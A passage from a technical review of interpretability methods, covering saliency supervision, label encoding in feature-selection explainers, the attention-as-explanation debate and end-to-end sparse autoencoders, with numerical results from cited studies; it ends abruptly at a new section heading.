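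But more plausible maps can't fully explain the higher accuracy. The full method was the most accurate, although its maps were less plausible on average than those of the model trained only on labels.

Ying and colleagues therefore analysed four million individual predictions. Among the predictions with the most faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when the explanation was also highly plausible, compared with about 12.5% when it was highly implausible. Among those with the least faithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. They conclude that supervision helps by making faithful explanations more plausible, but acknowledge that the pattern may not be causal. For example, easy questions could make a model both more accurate and more likely to focus on the right object.

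### Poor annotations and learned masks

The case for matching maps also depends on the quality of the reference maps. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares masks from Segment Anything, a general model that outlines objects, with masks from a small network trained alongside the classifier. Segment Anything has no information about the task, and in a picture of dogs it may outline mostly the surroundings. The classifier learns to match its heat map to the mask through binary cross-entropy rather than KL, which means each pixel is treated as a separate yes-or-no question.

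| Photo collection | No mask | Segment Anything | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6% | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| LabelMe | 80.3% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Caltech101 | 99.95% | 99.80% | 99.98% |
| SUN09 | 81.8% | 79.7% | 82.5% |

Segment Anything's masks lowered accuracy on all four collections, by up to 2.7 points. This supports Hong and colleagues' claim that poor supervision can do harm, but not their claim that such outside masks improve performance. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a mask that omits relevant parts of the object raises the lowest error a model can reach on ordinary data.

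The learned masks did better, but using them drops the argument's main premise, that people know what matters. The ALIGN network learns to keep regions that make the classifier confident in the correct label and to remove the rest. If the classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, the mask can learn to keep the grass, and matching the heat map to that mask would reinforce the mistake.

Tests on new photo collections gave mixed results. Hong and colleagues trained on each of four collections and tested on the other three, for 12 combinations. ALIGN did best among the compared methods in eight, but did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

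### When better accuracy on shifted data is evidence

Defenders of matching importance maps to human evidence can reply that shortcuts hidden from the maps matter little if accuracy improves on shifted data. They argue that a model that still relied on a shortcut would fail when the shortcut stopped working.

This inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can also improve by using the right evidence better while relying on the shortcut just as often. Suppose a network classifies half of all images using a shortcut and the other half using the object. The shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of ordinary images and 10% of shifted images.

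| Network | Images decided by the shortcut | Accuracy when using the object | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 80% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Uses the shortcut less | 40% | 80% | 86% | 52% |
| Recognises objects better | 50% | 94% | 94.5% | 52% |

Both changes raise accuracy on shifted data by seven points. They differ only in their effect on ordinary accuracy, which falls when a network gives up a useful shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues often saw this drop when accuracy without the shortcut improved, which supports their conclusion that some networks really changed what they used. In VisFIS, accuracy rose on both tests, so its gain may come from both changes.

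The inference is strongest when the shift breaks a known shortcut and leaves the relevant evidence intact. ALIGN's tests change many things at once, because photo collections differ in their cameras, scenes and choice of objects. A gain on these tests therefore doesn't show which feature the network stopped using. Researchers also need a control with random annotations, because any extra loss term might make a network more robust. They should choose their settings without looking at the shifted test, as Ying and colleagues did. If researchers can isolate the shortcut, they can test for it more directly by showing the network the shortcut alone.

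Scores on ordinary data are a poor substitute for testing on shifted data. Ying and colleagues tried to predict models' accuracy on shifted data from several measures of whether a model was right for the right reasons. Accuracy on the ordinary test alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding those measures lowered the correlation to 0.852.

Training can change what a model uses and still leave its maps unfaithful. When the coloured square revealed the class in 95% of training images, combining all four objectives made Dembinsky and colleagues' ResNet more accurate without the shortcut and more reliant on the clothing, and made its maps more plausible. Yet faithfulness fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this as the maps having moved further towards the clothing than the network's decisions had. The original network's maps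 could be more faithful because they highlighted the square it was using.

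## The case against: an explanation can carry the answer without the reasons

An explanation can bring the KL divergence close to zero without containing any of the reasons for the prediction. Jethani and colleagues describe how this happens when researchers train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor sees only those features and outputs label probabilities. The selector can work out the label by itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of features, a failure called encoding.

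Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and ten corner pixels are black in every image. The selector reveals the first of these pixels when the image shows a 0, the second when it shows a 1, and so on. The predictor learns which pixel stands for which digit, so it can identify the digit from the pixel's position, even though the pixel's value is always the same. If the model being explained gives the correct digit a probability of 99% and splits the rest evenly, the predictor can output exactly those probabilities, for a KL of zero. Without an explanation, if all digits were equally common, it could only give each digit 10%, for a KL of 2.22.

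The code works only if the predictor can tell a revealed black pixel from a hidden one, for example because hidden pixels have a special value. If hidden pixels were black, the selector could still encode the digit by revealing white pixels in different places.

Matching the model's full output instead of its top label doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the answer. For a 200-word film review, the selector could divide the probability of "positive" into 200 bands, each half a percentage point wide, and assign one band to each word position. It would then reveal only the word whose position matches the band containing the model's probability. If the predictor outputs the middle of that band, the KL divergence is at most about 0.0025, even when the revealed word is "the".

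### Why training favours a code

Jethani and colleagues analyse two methods, L2X (from *Learning to Explain*) and INVASE. Both train the selector and the predictor to maximise the average of

log q(label | selected features) − λ · (number of selected features)

although L2X replaces the penalty with a fixed number of features. For a fixed target, raising the first term lowers the forward KL.

They prove that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a size penalty selects at most one feature. The selector can assign each class its own feature, so the predictor can identify the class with certainty. Selecting more features can't improve the prediction, and each extra one adds λ to the penalty. A related result shows that when labels are uncertain, each pattern of selected features can represent a different set of probabilities.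 An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 patterns of at most two pixels.

Their other main result concerns features that only determine which rule applies. Suppose that for patients with chest pain and abnormal troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death, while for patients with normal troponin a chest X-ray does. A good explanation would include the troponin result. But if the selector shows the heart scan only when troponin is abnormal, the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The best-scoring explanation therefore omits troponin, because doing so uses one fewer feature without reducing accuracy.

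### Experiments with an independent evaluator

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is hidden with 50% probability, regardless of the input's content. The pattern of visible features therefore carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X has to learn from their values. An evaluator retrained on the explanations, as in ROAR, could learn the encoding.

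Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same random way and trains the selector to do well with that predictor. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the predictor and selector jointly. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, where a network that sees the whole image reaches 97.8%.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
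|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy by revealing one pixel per image. With EVAL-X, its accuracy was 11.4%, about what a classifier would score by always answering 1, the most common digit in the test set.

The contrast between L2X and REAL-X overstates the benefit of random training, because Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selections that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's. A method that encodes the answer in its selection can meet that target with one pixel, while a method that doesn't needs many more. BASE-X is the fairer comparison for REAL-X, and the gap between them is still 30 points.

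In three synthetic datasets with 11 features, the sign of one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. The table shows how often each method selected that feature.

| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

In theory, the jointly trained methods should never select this feature. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher rates to imperfect optimisation in INVASE and, in L2X, to a feature limit that sometimes left room for it. The omission barely affected EVAL-X's accuracy, which on the first dataset was 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.4% with L2X's.

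Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These rankings measure plausibility and favour selections that show more of the chest. But the other methods' selections also contained little evidence according to EVAL-X. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X, on a dataset where about half the patients had the condition.

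### The price of random training

A predictor trained on random subsets must handle every possible selection, including useless ones. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate network for each one and compare the results with EVAL-X's. EVAL-X underestimated how well the selections separated the two labels by at most 0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This error was enough to swap L2X and INVASE in the ranking on one dataset.

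No one can repeat this check on MNIST, because each image has about 10²³⁶ subsets of pixels. The random masks also leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X almost never trains on an image with fewer than 300 visible pixels. L2X's single pixel, like any other small selection, is therefore an unfamiliar input. The 11.4% may not accurately measure what one pixel reveals, though no single pixel could reveal enough to identify digits with 96% accuracy. Varying the share of visible pixels during training should make EVAL-X more reliable.

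REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first synthetic dataset, 10.7% of its selected features had no bearing on the label, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work on random selections of features.

Training the predictor on random masks doesn't remove every way to exploit it. REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST was seven points higher with its own predictor than with EVAL-X, although both networks were trained on random masks. The selector may have found selections that exploit its own predictor's particular errors.

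### Which losses are exposed

A code can form when the network that turns the explanation into q trains on the selector's choices. This can happen even if the original model is frozen. L2X can explain a frozen model, but its second network trains alongside the selector and can learn a code. A code can form for the same reason in the sufficient subset training of Bassan and colleagues and in UNIREX, whose classifier trains on the words its extractor picks.

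FACE and activation matching compute q with the frozen model itself. That model never trains on the explanations, so it can't learn a code invented for them.

But a selector can exploit what a frozen model already associates with each label. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, discuss reviews like "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." Only "not great" describes the film, but "terrible" alone is a stronger sign of a negative review. Suppose the frozen model gives the full review a 95% chance of being negative, "terrible" alone 93% and "not great" alone 80%. The KL divergence is 0.003 for "terrible" and 0.094 for "not great", so minimizing the loss selects the word about the reviewer's day.

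Explainers for fixed models can also be wrong about some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) studies networks that learn to predict importance scores in one step, instead of computing them slowly for each input. In one example, a language model classified a pizza review as negative. The fast explainer wrongly highlighted "Better than" and missed "not amazing", which the slower method found. The proposed method estimates which fast explanations are unreliable and uses more computation on those.

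### Explanations that leak the label

A leak can occur even without a trained selector. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines methods that explain one chosen class, including LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP. These methods can give low scores to evidence against the chosen class. Keeping only the top-scoring features then makes that class look more likely than it is.

In their example, a hospital discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. If the explanation drops the word "denies" from "pt denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%. If the patient was readmitted and the method explained that outcome, the explanation would predict the label better than the full summary. They prove that explanations can outpredict the full input on average across a dataset when the method has access to the true label, but not when the explanation depends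 only on the input. Using the model's predicted label avoids the average gain but can still exaggerate the predicted class in individual cases.

Forward KL helps here. Moving from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.80, 0.20) gives a KL of 0.16, so an explanation that restores "denies" and the original probabilities has a lower loss. *Don't be fooled* shows that, among methods without access to the true label, the best ranking of features under its evaluation minimises

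KL( p(y | all features) || p(y | top n% of features) )

averaged over inputs and values of n. This supports matching the whole prediction distribution, provided that an independent network computes the second term. With a jointly trained predictor, a code could reproduce the 55% exactly.

### How a size limit brings encoding back

Even an independent evaluator can score an encoding explanation higher than the alternatives if explanations have to be short. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is heads, and matches b 90% of the time when c is tails. The selector reveals a in the first case and b in the second, but never c.

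Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a can infer that c is heads, and reaches 90%. Puli and colleagues define encoding by this difference. An explanation encodes if the choice of features adds information about the label beyond their values:

p(label | values shown, choice of features) ≠ p(label | values shown)

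The table compares four explanations, assuming that the model's prediction is the true 90/10 distribution and that each predictor is as good as possible.

| Explanation | Flips shown | KL, jointly trained predictor | KL, independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c is heads, b if c is tails | 1 | 0 | 0.116 |
| Always a | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Always c | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| c and whichever of a or b it points to | 2 | 0 | 0 |

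The independent evaluator penalizes the encoding explanation but still ranks it above the other one-flip explanations. The honest two-flip explanation scores best only if the penalty for one extra feature is below 0.116. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, because the values of its selected features already reproduce the full prediction, so the choice of features adds no information. But a limit on the explanation's size can rule that explanation out.

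Tests that delete the explanation don't solve the problem either. When c is heads and the test removes a, the remaining flips carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score even though it omits c.

Puli and colleagues propose measuring how much information the choice adds once the values are known. This quantity is 0.10 nats in the coin example and zero for any explanation that doesn't encode. Their score, STRIPE-X, builds on it and ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. This standard is strict. An explanation that always shows the same useless feature would outrank a mostly informative one that encodes, because showing the same feature every time isn't encoding. They also used STRIPE-X to detect encoding in explanations that a language model generated for film-review sentiment.

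*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can leak through features like c even without the special conditions in Jethani and colleagues' proofs. The leaks can occur with any number of classes, and whether or not the rules use different sets of features.

### The dispute over attention

If very different importance maps can accompany the same prediction, a matching prediction is little evidence that a particular map is right.

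Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classifiers and question-answering systems, mostly LSTMs with attention. They kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed, then searched separately for each text for new attention weights α′ as far as possible from the original weights α:

maximise JSD(α′, α), subject to TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ 0.01

"Attention is not Explanation" compares a network's original attention map with an alternative one, using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure the difference between the maps and total variation distance (TVD) to measure the difference between the resulting outputs, ŷ and ŷ′. For question answering, the output could change by up to 0.05. On many texts, the paper reports alternative maps whose JSD from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original attention focused on "waste"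 and the new attention on "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01.

With two labels, such maps are easy to find. The output depends on one number, the average of the scores s_t that the final layer assigns to the word vectors, weighted by attention:

logit = Σ α_t · s_t

"Attention is not Explanation" searches for different attention weights that leave a model's prediction nearly unchanged. An average review in its IMDb dataset has 179 words, so the search can vary 179 weights and only has to keep their sum at one and the logit nearly fixed. An LSTM's vector for each word also reflects the neighbouring words, so "waste" and "was" could both have a score of −4.6. Moving all the attention from one to the other would then leave the output at 0.01.

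Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients. On IMDb, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.44 for the LSTM and 0.67 for a network that encodes each word separately. This suggests that mixing context into the word vectors is a large part of why attention and gradients disagree. In one exception to the general pattern, changing the attention of a network that detected diabetes from hospital records often did change its output, probably because a few words were decisive.

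"Attention is not Explanation" found that very different attention maps could yield nearly the same prediction, and concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations. But it acknowledged that the network's own attention component might be unlikely to produce the alternative maps, and that one prediction may have several valid explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, pressed both points. In their view, attention offers an explanation, not the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had found separate weights for each text, not a model that would produce such weights itself. They therefore trained a new model to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention away:

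loss = TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_original) − λ · KL(α_new || α_original)

Because of the minus sign, a larger KL lowers the loss. The new map comes first in the KL, so the loss falls most when the new map puts weight on words to which the original gave almost none. In the table, the best-performing models have an average JSD above 0.4.

| Dataset | F-score, original | F-score, new | Change in output (TVD) | Change in attention (JSD) |
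|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

A single model can learn very different attention across a whole dataset and keep its predictions almost unchanged. On IMDb, a larger λ raised the JSD to 0.615, with an F-score of 0.905 and a TVD of 0.022. On the diabetes data, however, raising the JSD to 0.646 lowered the F-score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is often easy to manipulate, but argue that searching each text separately greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

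Their other tests were more favourable to attention. Replacing it with equal weights hardly affected performance on two news datasets, so they excluded both as uninformative. On the other datasets, they trained a simple network that reads each word without context and combines the words using attention weights from another model. The table gives its F-scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
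|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to move its attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best on three datasets and essentially tied on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter, while the manipulated attention usually doesn't.

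This is good evidence that ordinary attention isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful. The simple network tests whether the highlighted words help predict the label, not whether the LSTM relied on them. The weights could also encode the label, because the LSTM reads the whole text before setting them. The simple network trains on those weights, so it could learn from where the attention falls as well as from the words.

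The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with gradients convincing, and they say their own results should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in attention cautious. They defend attention mainly where people want a plausible explanation, or where tests on a specific model and dataset show that the attention weights are useful.

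They shifted attention with almost no change in predictions. This also supports Zhong and colleagues' warning that a model trained on human marks may attend to the marked words but reach its decision in some other way.

Researchers have since tried to improve on raw attention weights. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that combining attention with its gradient identified the words that mattered to a prediction better than attention alone. But Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), ask why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when other measures of word importance already exist.

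The dispute continues in recent applications. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but also checks its attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences from a legal case and measuring how the predictions change.

A model can also produce different outputs with similar attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models instructed not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way.

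## Whether equal outputs mean equal computation

The experiments on attention suggest that different computations can produce the same probabilities, so an explanation that matches a frozen model's output may not preserve how the model reached it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow the clearest test, because researchers can replace a language model's activations at one layer with the SAE's version, leave the rest of the model frozen, and check the output and every layer in between.

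### Two losses for a sparse autoencoder

GPT2-small, a language model from 2019, keeps a running total of 768 numbers for each token. Each layer reads this total and adds to it. An SAE turns the running total a at one layer into features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds a from the active ones:

features = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = D·features + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction in the 768-number space that one feature stands for. Braun and colleagues gave their SAEs 46,080 features and compared two main losses:

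standard loss = ‖a − â‖² + φ · (sum of the features)

end-to-end loss = KL between the outputs with and without the SAE + φ · (sum of the features)

The second term in each loss keeps most features at zero. As with FACE, the case for the KL term is that reconstruction error also counts errors that hardly affect the output, so a standard SAE may waste features on them. The end-to-end loss feeds â through all the remaining frozen layers, whereas FACE has only one layer left to run.

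Braun and colleagues chose three SAEs at layer 6 that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. The third was trained with an additional loss term for matching the model's activations in later layers.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features used across the dataset | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
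| End-to-end, with later layers matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60% fewer active features than the standard one. When Braun and colleagues instead held the number of active features fixed, both end-to-end versions raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice the training data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

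The last column of the table is a weaker test than KL divergence because it compares predictions with the actual next token, not with the original model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 90% in one place and 10% in another, and the model with the SAE gives it 10% and 90%. The average cross-entropy is the same, although the two models' predictions differ greatly in both places.

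### Different activations in later layers

Activations at every later layer were much further from the originals with the end-to-end SAE inserted than with the standard SAE. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be computing its output differently.

Suppose layer 7 raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 and layer 9 raises it by 1. An SAE could reconstruct the layer-6 activation so that layer 7 adds nothing and layer 9 adds 4. The KL divergence would be zero, but anyone who used the SAE's features to trace the prediction would credit the wrong layer. Freezing the weights doesn't rule this out, because the same weights can produce different intermediate results from an activation they would never normally receive.

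Large differences in later layers can also come from shrinkage, which is less worrying. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's activations had on average only 31% of their original length (leaving out the first token of each text), compared with 92% for the standard SAE. GPT2-small rescales the running total before each layer uses it, so shrinkage has little effect on the next layer's input. But each layer's output is then added to a smaller total. A vector of length 2 is a fifth as long as a total of length 10, but about two-thirds as long once that total has shrunk to 3.1. Shrinkage therefore alters the later computation, though more mildly than rerouting would. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the differences for the end-to-end SAEs were much smaller, but still larger than for the standard SAE.

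Another harmless cause is that the SAE may have dropped information the model never uses. The running total would have carried that information forward, so its absence shows up as an error at every later layer. Braun and colleagues found a case of this at layer 10, in the SAE trained to match later layers. Along one direction, its rebuilt activations had a correlation of only 0.26 with the originals on tokens after the first. When they replaced the original model's activations along that direction with values from other texts, the output changed by a KL of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The standard SAE reproduced this nearly irrelevant direction accurately, and a region of its dictionary associated with the direction held 593 features, compared with two for the SAE trained to match later layers.

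Activation error alone therefore can't show that the computation has changed. Braun and colleagues' results with different random seeds are stronger evidence that equal outputs don't guarantee equal computation. Two end-to-end SAEs that started from different random weights learned quite different features, even though they reproduced the output about equally well, while two standard SAEs learned similar features. If many dictionaries give the same output, a low KL can't show which of them, if any, the model uses.

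### Matching the later layers too

Braun and colleagues' repair adds a penalty for differences at the layers after the SAE. If the SAE sits at layer l of a model with L layers, the extra term is:

β / (L − l) · Σ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖², summed over the later layers k

Here a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer k, and â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation with the SAE inserted. In the "Paris" example, this term would penalise the SAE for shifting computation from layer 7 to layer 9. It doesn't penalise errors at layer 6 itself, so the SAE can still drop information there as long as this doesn't change the activations at later layers.

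The repaired SAE's errors in later layers were almost as low as the standard SAE's. The extra term directly trains for this, so the result mainly shows that the training worked. The better evidence is that features became similar across seeds again, which no term in the loss requires. The extra term raised the number of active features per token from 27.5 to 36.8, still about half the standard SAE's number. In automated tests, the repaired SAE's features were at least as easy to interpret as the standard SAE's.

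The repair was only partial. The activations at layer 6 still had only 56% of their original length. The SAE's directions also fell into two groups, one close to the standard SAE's and one very different. The different group could contain the functionally important features that the standard loss misses, or it could be a remnant of the problem the extra term was meant to solve. Braun and colleagues' comparison can't show which explanation is right.

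If the activations at the first layer after the SAE matched exactly for every token, the frozen layers from there on would compute exactly what they normally compute. Matching downstream activations therefore constrains how the model reaches its output. But it constrains the rebuilt activation as a whole, and different sets of features can add up to the same activation, as with FACE's concepts.

### How stable ordinary features are

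The standard SAE is a less reliable baseline than Braun and colleagues' results suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the design Braun and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

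The result also depends on how stability is measured. Braun and colleagues matched each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, so several features could share one match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, based on one-to-one matching. It counts a feature as shared only if matching by input weights and by output directions gives the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7. The same pair of SAEs could look stable on the first measure but not on the second.

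Two SAEs can learn different features that represent the same information. If a model stores something in a plane, both SAEs can find the plane but use different axes for it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this pattern in a synthetic model where they knew the true features. In SAEs for real models, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. Individual unstable features had little effect, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

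This weakens seed instability as an objection to standard SAEs, but it's unclear whether it does the same for end-to-end SAEs. Braun and colleagues compared individual directions, so their end-to-end SAEs might also have found the same subspaces with different axes. Comparing the subspaces, and the effect of removing each one, would show whether they did.

*PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar split in networks trained to solve physics equations. When the SAE was retrained with different seeds, the average similarity between matched features was only about 0.35. The measure of where the causal effects lie stayed stable, but this was tested by retraining the physics network with different seeds instead of the SAE.

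Stability alone is also not enough. Braun and colleagues' standard SAEs were stable across seeds, yet one used hundreds of features for a direction that hardly affected the output.

### A short KL fine-tune

Later work asks whether the KL term is needed throughout training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs with the standard reconstruction loss and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens, typically 0.5% to 10% of the total. The loss for this last stage is:

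½ · ( ‖a − â‖² + α · KL ), where α = reconstruction error / KL

Recomputing α for every batch makes the two terms equal. If the reconstruction error is 2 and the KL is 0.01, α is 200 and both terms equal 2. Without this step, one term could dominate the other, since Karvonen found that they differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

The fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, in about half the time. With only 20, it did worse and hadn't converged.

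Karvonen also repeated the fine-tune with KL alone. The cross-entropy on held-out text was almost the same as with both terms, but the reconstruction error was much higher. Braun and colleagues saw the same warning sign, and Karvonen's result shows it in a newer and larger model. Two SAEs can have nearly the same output score even when their activations differ greatly.

Another of Karvonen's experiments suggests that much of the improvement from KL training has little to do with finding better features. Changing the SAE's weights by a matrix of rank 2, a very restricted adjustment, gave more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights. Adding a small correction after the SAE instead gave about 60%, and combining such a correction with the fine-tuning added almost nothing. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained only on reconstruction share a simple error that several methods can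 remove. A large fall in KL may therefore reflect the removal of that error rather than a change in what the features represent.

The order of the two outputs in the KL term also varies. Karvonen, like Braun and colleagues, puts the output of the model with the SAE first, while *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) puts the original model's output first when it trains KL-based SAEs as baselines. None of these papers compares the two orders.

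### Adapting the language model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, freeze the SAE and add small trainable matrices to the language model's layers. They train these matrices to minimise the KL divergence between the adapted model's output with the SAE inserted and the original model's output. The training target is fixed, but training can change the computation the model uses to match it.

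Training this way on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap on Google's Gemma models. End-to-end training took 3 to 20 times as long to reach the same cross-entropy on Gemma-2-2B. The loss improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens.

A lower divergence doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. In the experiments that produced the 30% to 55% range, Chen, Engels and Tegmark adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the SAE received the same activations as before and produced the same features for every token. The explanation hadn't changed, yet up to half of the gap disappeared because training had made the later layers better at using it. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement.

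Chen, Engels and Tegmark checked whether adaptation made the model compute its outputs less like the original model. Over 500,000 tokens, the adapted model's later activations were slightly closer to the original's than they had been before adaptation. This is reassuring about the activations, but adaptation changed the weights that process them, so similar activations no longer guarantee the same computation.

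They accept that a changed model won't suit every use, but argue that anyone who inserts an SAE is already studying an altered model, and that theirs is closer to the original. This is a good argument for studying the model with the SAE in place, but a weaker one for using the SAE to explain the original model, since the adapters may be compensating for information that the SAE lost.

Their method may be most useful when researchers insert several SAEs at once to trace how features in one layer affect features in another, because the SAEs' small errors compound badly. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters reduced cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78.

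### Interventions on the features

A more direct test is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Karvonen used SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that includes three such interventions:

- RAVEL edits features to change one fact, such as the country a city is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one concept and measures how much worse a small classifier for that concept becomes.
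- Spurious correlation removal deletes the features for a misleading cue and measures whether a classifier stops relying on it.

SAEs trained end to end scored notably lower on all three than SAEs trained on reconstruction, despite similar cross-entropy. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had a reconstruction term throughout training, so training on KL alone can't explain the lower scores. Karvonen concludes that the end-to-end SAEs may have learned fundamentally different features that achieve a similar KL.

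The short fine-tune improved ReLU SAEs' scores on RAVEL but worsened them on spurious correlation removal. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and mostly in the opposite direction. One possible cause of these mixed results is that KL training needs whole passages of text, so each batch contains related tokens, while reconstruction training can shuffle tokens from many texts. Karvonen tested this for the fine-tune by increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32, which made little difference. He did not repeat the test for full end-to-end training.

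These scores are evidence against using end-to-end SAEs to edit a model, but they don't show whether the features are faithful. The tests use concepts that people chose, and a model may not store "country" and "language" separately. Karvonen raises the possibility that end-to-end features are closer to the model's real computation and score badly because that computation is more tangled than the tests assume.

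The adapted models of Chen, Engels and Tegmark did better on two of the same tests. The best score for spurious correlation removal rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and for targeted probe perturbation from 0.372 to 0.412. Chen, Engels and Tegmark also amplified single feature directions to steer the model towards a topic. The largest gain was for a feature about Donald Trump. Amplifying it raised the likelihood of matching texts by 2.5 points more in the adapted model than in the original, on a scale of 0 to 100. For three other features the gain was between 0.4 and 1 point. Since the SAE was the same in both models, the gains came from making the model more responsive to the SAE's features. They provide no new evidence about whether the original model used those features.

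A more direct test would make the same change in the original model and in the SAE. Researchers could add a feature's direction to the original model's activation, leave the rest of the activation alone, and record how the output changes. They could then increase the same feature inside the SAE and compare the two changes with KL. If the SAE preserves the model's computation, the changes should agree for small and large edits. An end-to-end SAE that relies on an unusual computation should fail this test, even if its unedited outputs match the original model's perfectly. None of these papers reports this comparison.

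### Students that copy a teacher's outputs

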